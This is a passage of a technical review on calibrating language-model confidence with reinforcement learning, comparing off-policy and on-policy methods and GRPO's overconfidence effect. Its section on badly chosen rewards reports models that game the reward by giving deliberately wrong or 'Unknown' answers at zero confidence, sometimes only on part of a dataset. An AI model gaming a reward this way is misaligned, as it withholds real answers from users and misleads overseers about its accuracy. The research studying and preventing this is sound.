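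The file must contain enough type B solutions to estimate their accuracy reliably. If 200 of 1,000 solutions are type B, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.5 points. If only ten are type B, it is about 15 points. If the file has none, neither weights nor a more flexible model can recover the missing information.

Testing on more recordings won't reveal the problem if the same behaviour policy produced them. Hathidara scored the offline agent's confidence on recordings of the untrained agent, so those results don't measure how accurate its confidence would be on its own episodes. Ni and colleagues tested their companion on answers from the finished model, so its ECE already includes any error that came from learning on older answers.

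A language model's confidence in the same answer can change depending on who seems to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six chat models possible answers to exam questions, placing each answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 points when confidence was the probability of the word "true", 18 points for written percentages, and 27 points for phrases such as "somewhat high". Calibration was also worse for these answers. A model that learns to judge recorded answers in the user's message might therefore be overconfident when it judges its own replies. This is untested, since the study included no calibration training, but developers could avoid the risk by putting recorded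 answers in the model's reply instead.

### Why the weights fail on long texts

Weighting makes the average noisier, even in the example with two types, because a few heavily weighted records dominate it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, 1,000 records with weights of 0.25 or 4 are equivalent to only about 308 unweighted records.

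Usually nobody has sorted the answers into types, and the weight has to come from the probability of the whole text. It is then a product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026) points out that its variance grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Suppose that at every token the old model chose between two words with equal probability, and the current model chooses between them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, a small difference, but the product soon becomes unusable:

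| Length of answer | Variance of the weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | about 9,050 |
| 100 tokens | 1.7 | about 3,700 |
| 500 tokens | 144 | about 70 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | less than 1 |

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also concludes that the exact correction for whole sequences is usually unusable because its numerical range and variance are too large.

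Practical algorithms accept some bias to reduce the variance. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio and ignores the tokens before it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this keeps the variance low but doesn't correct for how likely the current model was to reach that point in the text. It proposes multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token, which makes the correction exact without adding variance from later tokens. GSPO instead takes the geometric mean of all the ratios. In the example above, a 1,000-token text with equal numbers of both words has a true weight of 0.007 but a geometric mean of 0.995, so GSPO would barely correct it.

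A gentler compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit regressions with several such powers and average them, choosing the proportions from the data. For the two types of solution, a power of one half changes the weights to 0.5 and 2. The 1,000 records then have an effective sample size of 640 instead of 308, but the model learns to report 0.65, halfway between the uncorrected 0.80 and the correct 0.50.

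Their method needs only labelled old data and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. For calibration, developers could sample fresh answers from the current model without checking whether they are correct, count how many are of each type, and weight the records by type. These weights don't grow with the length of the text. However, it is difficult to know in advance which types differ in accuracy.

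### Pushing down the same bad answer without limit

The errors so far affect only the confidence report. When training also changes the answers, old records can make the model itself break down. Le Roux and colleagues explain why with rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If REINFORCE uses recorded answers as though they were fresh, its expected update maximizes

Σ₊ μ(y) log π(y) − Σ₋ μ(y) log π(y),

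where μ is the behaviour policy, π is the current model, and the two sums run over right and wrong answers. The first sum can't rise above zero. The second part has no upper limit, because log π(y) goes to minus infinity as the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero.

Suppose "Sydney" makes up 30% of the recorded answers to the question about Australia's capital. In on-policy training, once the model's probability of answering Sydney has fallen to 0.003, the answer appears in only about three of every 1,000 samples, so training almost stops lowering its probability. In off-policy training, Sydney still makes up 30% of the recorded answers, so every pass through them lowers its probability again. Cutting that probability from 0.003 to 0.000003 improves the objective as much as cutting it from 0.3 to 0.0003. Because the same parameters produce the model's other outputs, these updates damage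 those outputs too.

Discarding the wrong answers prevents the collapse, but the model then learns nothing from them. Lowering the baseline has a similar effect because it reduces the weight on wrong answers. With rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a baseline of −0.5 gives them weights of +1.5 and −0.5, and a baseline of −1 gives wrong answers no weight. In on-policy training, the baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average, but with recorded data it also changes what the model learns. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding some supervised fine-tuning on the behaviour policy's outputs, which keeps the model close to the recorded data.

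Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, treats right and wrong answers differently:

- A right answer always has a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning.
- A wrong answer has its importance weight, π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1.

If the behaviour policy gave Sydney a probability of 0.3, its weight is 0.1 when the current model's probability is 0.03, and 0.01 when it is 0.003. The push against Sydney weakens as it would in on-policy training. The cap prevents a few wrong answers with very large weights from destabilizing the model. Right answers keep their full weight because an importance weight would nearly stop the model from learning from right answers it rarely gives.

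Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and each method then made one pass through them. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the required phrase "The answer is". PPO made little progress because an example stops affecting training once the model's probability for it has moved too far. DPO did better but remained well below TOPR, which also beat training on correct answers alone.

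In a later experiment with several rounds of sampling and training, TOPR reached 79.6% accuracy when each problem contributed at most one right solution and wrong solutions filled the rest of the batch, compared with 75.4% when it used uniform sampling. Wrong answers were surprisingly useful in general, and accuracy was highest when right answers had only 10% to 20% of the total weight.

Removing the cap on the importance weights did not change accuracy under the default settings. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened a separate limit on the size of updates, TOPR still improved on the base model, but with uncapped weights, 31% of the final model's solutions were bad, compared with 12% for the base model.

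These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. The data was also only mildly off-policy, since the model itself had written it at the start of each round. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with data from a different source. A cap that stabilizes answers can still correct confidence poorly. In the example with two types of solution, capping the weights at 1 lowers one from 4 to 1 and leaves the other at 0.25, so the model learns to report 0.65 instead of 0.50.

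*BAPO* (2025) found a related problem at the token level. Relaxing PPO's limits to let more low-probability tokens from bad outputs into the updates lowered performance and made the model's output probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens sooner. This would probably make confidence computed from token probabilities more extreme, though the experiment didn't measure that.

Recorded confidence reports raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the behaviour policy reported 0.7 on half of its answers and 1.0 on the other half, and 70% of each half are correct. The average Brier rewards are 0.79 and 0.70. Both are positive, so REINFORCE on the recorded reports becomes weighted imitation, and at the optimum the model writes 0.7 only 53% of the time. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.745 makes the average reward positive for 0.7 and negative for 1.0, but the negative reward again pushes a log-probability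 down without limit. Sampling the report from the current model avoids both problems.

### Judging recorded text instead of imitating it

Another way to learn from bad text is to have the model label it. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, do this with document summaries that contain planted errors, such as "October" where the document has "November". Their method, Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), has three steps:

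1. They attach a small output layer, the head, partway through the language model. For every token in the summary, it gives a probability that the token is faithful to the document.
2. They train the head, along with a small set of added weights inside the model (a LoRA adapter), on the recorded labels.
3. They discard the head, keep the adapter, and let the model write summaries in the ordinary way.

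The loss is the log score, which has a best possible value. As the probability that "October" is faithful approaches zero, so does the gradient. Training also never directly lowers the probability of writing "October", the step that causes problems in plain REINFORCE.

They then measured factuality on 11 summarization datasets not used in training. Another model scored each sentence from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-8B, TOPL averaged 0.871, compared with 0.853 for SFT and 0.847 for DPO. A version that labelled whole summaries instead of tokens scored 0.843. TOPL also scored highest with Gemma-3-4B, but not with Llama-3.1-8B, where it was competitive with the best alternative.

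When Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random as a control, factuality dropped sharply for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen still scored higher than its untrained version. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore not come from learning which tokens are wrong.

Huang and colleagues don't measure calibration. The head produces a probability of correctness for each token, but they discard it without checking whether tokens marked 0.7 are faithful 70% of the time. Their results do suggest that learning to judge someone else's text can change what a model writes.

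Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama to check maths solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter one. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 71%. Much of that gain came from learning the format, since unreadable verdicts fell from 34% to 1%. If unreadable verdicts were counted as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%.

### Self-knowledge or general judgement

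How much it harms a model to train on answers that aren't its own depends partly on what it learns to use to judge correctness. It might learn to use information about its own state that other models lack, such as whether it remembers a fact. Or it might learn which questions are hard and which answers look wrong, and another model could learn that just as well.

The usual test for whether a model has private information about its own knowledge compares two predictors trained on the same record of that model's successes and failures. One predictor starts from the model itself and the other from a different model. *Looking Inward* (2024) sets out this test for calibration: if the model has such information, it should predict its own correctness better than the other model can.

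*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found small and mixed signs of self-knowledge in an early version of this experiment, which used two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Before answering a trivia question, each model predicted the probability that it would get it right. Model A's average prediction was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on questions that only A got right. The researchers then trained each model to predict A's successes and, separately, B's. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted B's successes better than A did (0.872 compared with 0.846).

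*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage in larger models. When Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to judge both models' answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Qwen was the better judge of both. Qwen's greater knowledge of the material could explain this, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the test without showing the answers. The two models then predicted either one's success about equally well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar null result for models that predict their own behaviour instead of their correctness.

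The null result may partly reflect how similar the models are. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On those questions, a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, then tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states predicted its correctness about 5% better than another model's did on factual questions, but had no advantage in maths. All the classifiers were much less accurate on this subset than on the full set, so a model's states do carry extra information about its own factual correctness, but the signal is weak.

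In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote a number while the trained ones used an added output layer.

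They compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability on the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are on any one option, from 0 when they are equal to 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney 90% and divides the rest equally among Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Its accuracy is 0.03, but its consistency is 0.69, the same as if the 90% were on Canberra.

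On questions close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy. Further away, it followed consistency:

| Qwen3.5-9B, tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, similar to the training problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model was far too confident when it reliably chose the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, the models' confidence switched from tracking accuracy to tracking how consistently they gave the same answer. Confidence also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy, and it tracked accuracy only in the domain the models were trained on.

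Accuracy tracking in effect stores how well a particular model did on particular kinds of question, so it should become outdated when the model changes. Consistency is computed from the model's current probabilities, so it should change with them, but it can't reveal errors the model makes confidently. Both predictions are untested, because Yax and colleagues always predicted the accuracy of the original model. They also studied only small models answering without written reasoning.

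### Training on other models' answers

If most of the skill is general judgement, other models' answers should be useful training data. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to judge eight models' answers to MMLU questions. Each prompt included the name of the model that wrote the answer. They compared this judge with specialists, which were copies of Qwen3-8B each trained on one model's answers. They trained both kinds of judge by supervised learning on labels marking each answer right or wrong, not by reinforcement learning.

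| Answers judged | Training data | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on MMLU | its own answers | 0.035 | 0.835 |
| | eight models' answers | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini on MMLU | its own answers | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| | eight other models' answers | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA answers | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| | eight models' MMLU answers | 0.105 | 0.896 |

The general judge did better than a specialist trained on Qwen3-8B's own answers, but the general judge's training data also included answers from Qwen3-8B, which was one of the eight models. Xiao and colleagues also gave the general judge as much data as all eight specialists combined, so it was trained on about eight times as many answers as any one of them. The result for Phi-3-mini is a cleaner test of training on other models' answers, because the general judge was trained on none of Phi-3-mini's, though it still had more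 data than the specialist.

Giving the judge the model's name also helped. For a version of the judge whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered its accuracy at predicting correctness from 78.9% to 76.3%. Like distinguishing type A from type B, knowing the name can let the judge learn a separate success rate for each source instead of one average.

Changing the questions hurt the judge's calibration more than changing the model did. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as the specialist, but its ECE was more than four times as high. Xiao and colleagues corrected this by fitting a curve from the judge's confidence to the actual success rate, using 5% of the TriviaQA data. ECE fell to 0.031 and AUROC stayed at 0.896.

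The same repair would work for the maths solutions at the start of this section. If the model reports 0.80 on everything, a developer could check 100 of its own fresh solutions, find that about half are right, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and map 0.80 to the measured fraction. However, the corrected report would still be the same for both types of solution.

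## On-policy fine-tuning: training the answer and the confidence together

On-policy training avoids the mismatch between recorded answers and the model's own, because the current model writes new answers at every step and states its confidence in each. Damani and colleagues use this approach in RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward is this score minus the squared difference between the confidence and the score.

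### One training step

Suppose the model writes four outputs about the capital of Australia. (The real runs used 32 per question.)

| Output | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.66 |
| Canberra, confidence 0.7 | 0.91 | +0.58 |
| Sydney, confidence 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.82 |
| Sydney, confidence 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.42 |

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each output in proportion to the last column. (Dividing by the standard deviation can push confidence towards certainty, and Damani and colleagues leave this step out.) Ordinary RLVR would give +0.5 to both Canberra outputs and −0.5 to both Sydney outputs, whatever their confidence. With the RLCR reward, the model also learns to be less confident when it answers Sydney, because the output with confidence 0.7 loses more probability than the one with 0.3.

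In the notation used for recorded answers, the objective is now

J(θ) = E[Y − (c − Y)²], with both a and c from π_θ(· | x).

Training now changes the answers, which were fixed in the off-policy version. If an update raises the share of Canberra answers from 50% to 70%, a model that can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones should report a confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the next batch of answers will reflect the change.

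Each new answer also needs a new label. One pass through 20,000 questions with 32 outputs each produces 640,000 answers to check. This takes little work if a program can compare each answer with a reference, as in these experiments, but a lot if an expert has to read each one.

The reward now shapes the answer too, and whether that makes the answers better or worse depends on the reward.

### Why the penalty has to be bounded

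Damani and colleagues prove their result for any reward of the form λY − S(c, Y), where λ is the value of a correct answer and S is the penalty from a proper scoring rule. The theorem has two parts:

- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence equals p, the chance that the answer is correct.
- Among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward, provided that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is never greater than λ.

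The first part holds because λY doesn't depend on the report. For the second, suppose p rises slightly and the report rises with it. The change in the report has almost no effect on the expected reward, because an honest report already maximizes it. The main effect is that a few wrong answers become right. Each adds the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence, λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. If this difference is never negative, a better answer never lowers the expected reward.

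For the Brier penalty, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log penalty, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report when λ = 1.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness plus Brier score (p²) | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
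| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, as calculated earlier, nonsense with a confidence of 0 beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Raising λ lowers this threshold, to about 2% at λ = 5, but never to zero.

A bounded penalty can also fail if it is too large relative to λ. With twice the Brier penalty and λ = 1, the average reward for an honest report is 2p² − p, which is negative for any chance p between 0 and 0.5.

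### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

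| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, ordinary RLVR reduced ECE, but only because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. Judging by the figures, average confidence also rose, from about 0.93 to nearly 1. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE went up. The AUROC of 0.50 means that the RLVR model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

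RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was within the margin of error of RLVR's. For example, when asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, both models named the wrong person, RLVR with 100% confidence and RLCR with 25%.

RLCR's average ECE on the other datasets was 0.21, which is less than half of RLVR's but still large, and the results varied widely. Compared with RLVR, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.06 on TriviaQA and from 0.88 to 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. Both models answered about 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so RLVR's usual near-certainty happened to be almost right. RLCR's error there must be mostly underconfidence, since a model that is wrong on only 9% of questions has little room to be overconfident.

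RLCR differs from RLVR in both its reward and its prompt, which instructs the model to analyze its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to RLVR cut its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from RLCR raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward. Removing the analysis also shortened RLCR's outputs by more than half.

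The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, which Damani and colleagues trained by supervised learning to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but was worse at ranking answers on the other datasets. In a second experiment, with training on maths problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, but the classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR again had the lower ECE on unfamiliar datasets, 0.25 compared with 0.33.

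When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR, its AUROC on maths matched the classifier's. But its accuracy on non-maths datasets fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

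The size of the benefit depends on the model. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR, but for Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23. The loss in accuracy was under one point in all of these in-domain comparisons, but Ni and colleagues found a loss of about ten points when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on harder maths.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The theorem predicts that a model trained with a badly chosen reward will learn to choose answers that are certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues first tested this in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options, then could either predict the next draw or give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with the Brier version of the reward, it predicted the next draw with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 nearly every time, which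 gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

They saw no such collapse with the log version on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07. But they measured this on questions that included both needed paragraphs, where the model is most often right and has the least to gain from giving up.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied the problem more generally. They let the value of a correct answer depend on the confidence, so a reward consists of any two functions: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that a reward leaves nothing to gain from deliberate errors or dishonest confidence if and only if it meets three conditions:

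- The slopes are in a fixed proportion, f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c, which makes the expected reward level off at the true probability.
- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so that this level point is a maximum.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

As confidence increases from 0, f can only rise and g can only fall, so the last condition means that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. The RLCR reward meets this condition because both functions are 0 at a confidence of 0. The Brier score alone does not, because at that confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Tan and colleagues also show that every reward that meets the conditions is a weighted average over abstention thresholds, possibly with constants added. This generalizes Wu and colleagues' derivation of the Brier reward.

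They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards that pass and rewards that fail. The table gives accuracy on the maths datasets BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" describe question difficulty within each dataset.

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
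| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 95.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Training on either calibration score alone destroyed the model's accuracy everywhere. When Tan and colleagues added a correctness reward that was too small, the damage was more selective. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This selective failure is harder to notice than total collapse, and Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could even rise during training while the model stops giving real answers on part of the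 dataset.

The theory doesn't predict how often a model will give up. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, well inside the range where giving up earns more reward, yet accuracy fell by only five points with the log score. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero. One possible explanation for the small drop on BigMath is that the model rarely tries giving up when most of its training questions are easy enough that an honest attempt earns more.

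The log score can be made safe by limiting how extreme the confidence can be and giving the score less weight. Tan and colleagues set a minimum confidence of 1/202 and multiplied the log score by 0.19. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

Rewards that meet all three conditions can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. One such reward gives c, the reported confidence, for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier score, either report loses 0.04. In the experiments, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily generally led to less overconfident models. But this one also lowered accuracy on medium DeepMath problems to 22.6%, even though a model gains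 nothing under it by answering wrongly on purpose. This can happen because the conditions describe the best possible policy, which training may not find.

### Holding the answer fixed

The model can't game the objective this way with recorded answers, because it doesn't choose them. The objective also doesn't need a correctness reward, which would add the same amount to the score whatever confidence the model reported for a given answer. The log score alone is therefore safe for recorded answers, although it reduced accuracy to zero in the on-policy runs.

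The protection comes from not training the answer, so it doesn't require old data. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model write a new answer to each question and then treat that answer as part of the prompt. The model adds a confidence from 0 to 10, and PPO updates the model only on the confidence. The reward is the log score, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. A report of 10 therefore has a higher expected reward than a report of 9 only if the answer's chance of being correct is above about 98%.

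Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA for two epochs cut ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model nearly always reported a confidence of 8 or more before training, but used most of the scale afterwards. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, training a model to rate each answer separately cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082.

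Calibration on TriviaQA also improved for four other models, but less evenly. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. Updates that change the confidence can also change the answers because the same parameters produce both, but training does not reward worse answers.

A small supervised network trained on the model's internal activations had a lower ECE than *Rewarding Doubt* for all five models, and a lower AUROC for four. The two methods used different prompts, so they scored different answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, 25% of the answers scored by the network were correct, compared with 42% for *Rewarding Doubt*, which makes the ECE figures hard to compare.

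The reinforcement learning model did better than the network on new kinds of question. After training on TriviaQA, it had an ECE of 0.115 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 0.210 for the network and 0.448 for the untrained model. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.293, no better than the untrained model's 0.282, though its AUROC was higher (0.64 compared with 0.54).

Damani and colleagues compared joint training with training only the confidence. They continued training the finished RLVR model with the Brier score as the only reward. When they trained the whole output, accuracy fell to zero. When they trained only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. RLCR had nearly the same accuracy, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

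This doesn't show that joint training is better in general, because the two runs also started from different models. RLCR started from the base model, while the other run started from a model whose stated confidence was already near certainty for almost every answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a poor starting point because it rarely varies its confidence, and reinforcement learning needs varied reports to compare. *Rewarding Doubt* started from an ordinary chat model and reached an AUROC of 0.86 without training the answers, although its questions were easier and didn't require reasoning over several paragraphs.

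## Why on-policy training can still produce overconfidence

A model can become overconfident even when it trains on its own fresh outputs, with a reward that makes honest confidence optimal and gives it nothing to gain from deliberately wrong answers. One cause is the way GRPO rescales rewards.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as the results of biological experiments. The model writes a group of probability reports for each question, and all of them are scored against the same observed outcome. The model becomes overconfident because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

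Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model's four reports are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows each report's Brier reward minus the group mean for each outcome. The last two columns average over the outcomes, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average, undivided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
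| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, training raises the honest report of 0.7 the most and lowers 0.9. Dividing makes training raise 0.9 the most and slightly lower 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.057 when the event happens and 0.168 when it doesn't, so dividing multiplies the gains from high confidence by about 18 but the losses by only about 6.

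In general, let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it doesn't. For a report c and a true probability p, the average push without the division is

p[S(c, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[S(c, 0) − μ₀].

Bereket and Leskovec show that, for large groups, the division changes this to approximately

(p/σ₁)[S(c, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀)[S(c, 0) − μ₀].

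Up to a constant factor, this is the update the model would get without the division if the true probability were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the example, p̃ is 0.87.

The formula becomes simpler once the model's reports are all close to one value c. A small change in the report then changes the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − c) if the event happens and 2c if it doesn't, so σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − c) to c. Substituting this gives

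p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c).

Training pushes the model to report the true odds multiplied by the odds it already reports. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model reports 0.7, the target is about 0.84. When the reports reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93. The reports keep rising to the top of the scale, and for an event with a probability below 0.5 they fall to the bottom. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because every smooth proper scoring rule has slopes in this same ratio.

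### What happened in the experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". Their model was only a table of probabilities for writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99, and its reward was the log score. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells. The labels came from a large experiment with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the test used genes not in the training data.

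| Method | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it, as the calculation predicts. These reports were on the right side of 0.5 about 75% of the time, so they were about 24 points too confident. AUROC also fell, because a model that reports only two values can't rank a 60% category below a 90% one. Accuracy was 75% for every method in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the genes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

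For the gene results, Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested GRPO at the same late training step as the other methods, even though its validation reward had started to drop early in training. The results therefore describe GRPO late in training rather than at its best. Stopping early would probably have reduced the gap.

Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect on real-world events. They trained pairs of forecasting agents that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation, one pair with the Brier score as the reward and one with the log score. In both pairs, the division worsened both scores but did not significantly change the accuracy of the agents' top choices. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. In their theory, when an event has more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability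 from one outcome to another.

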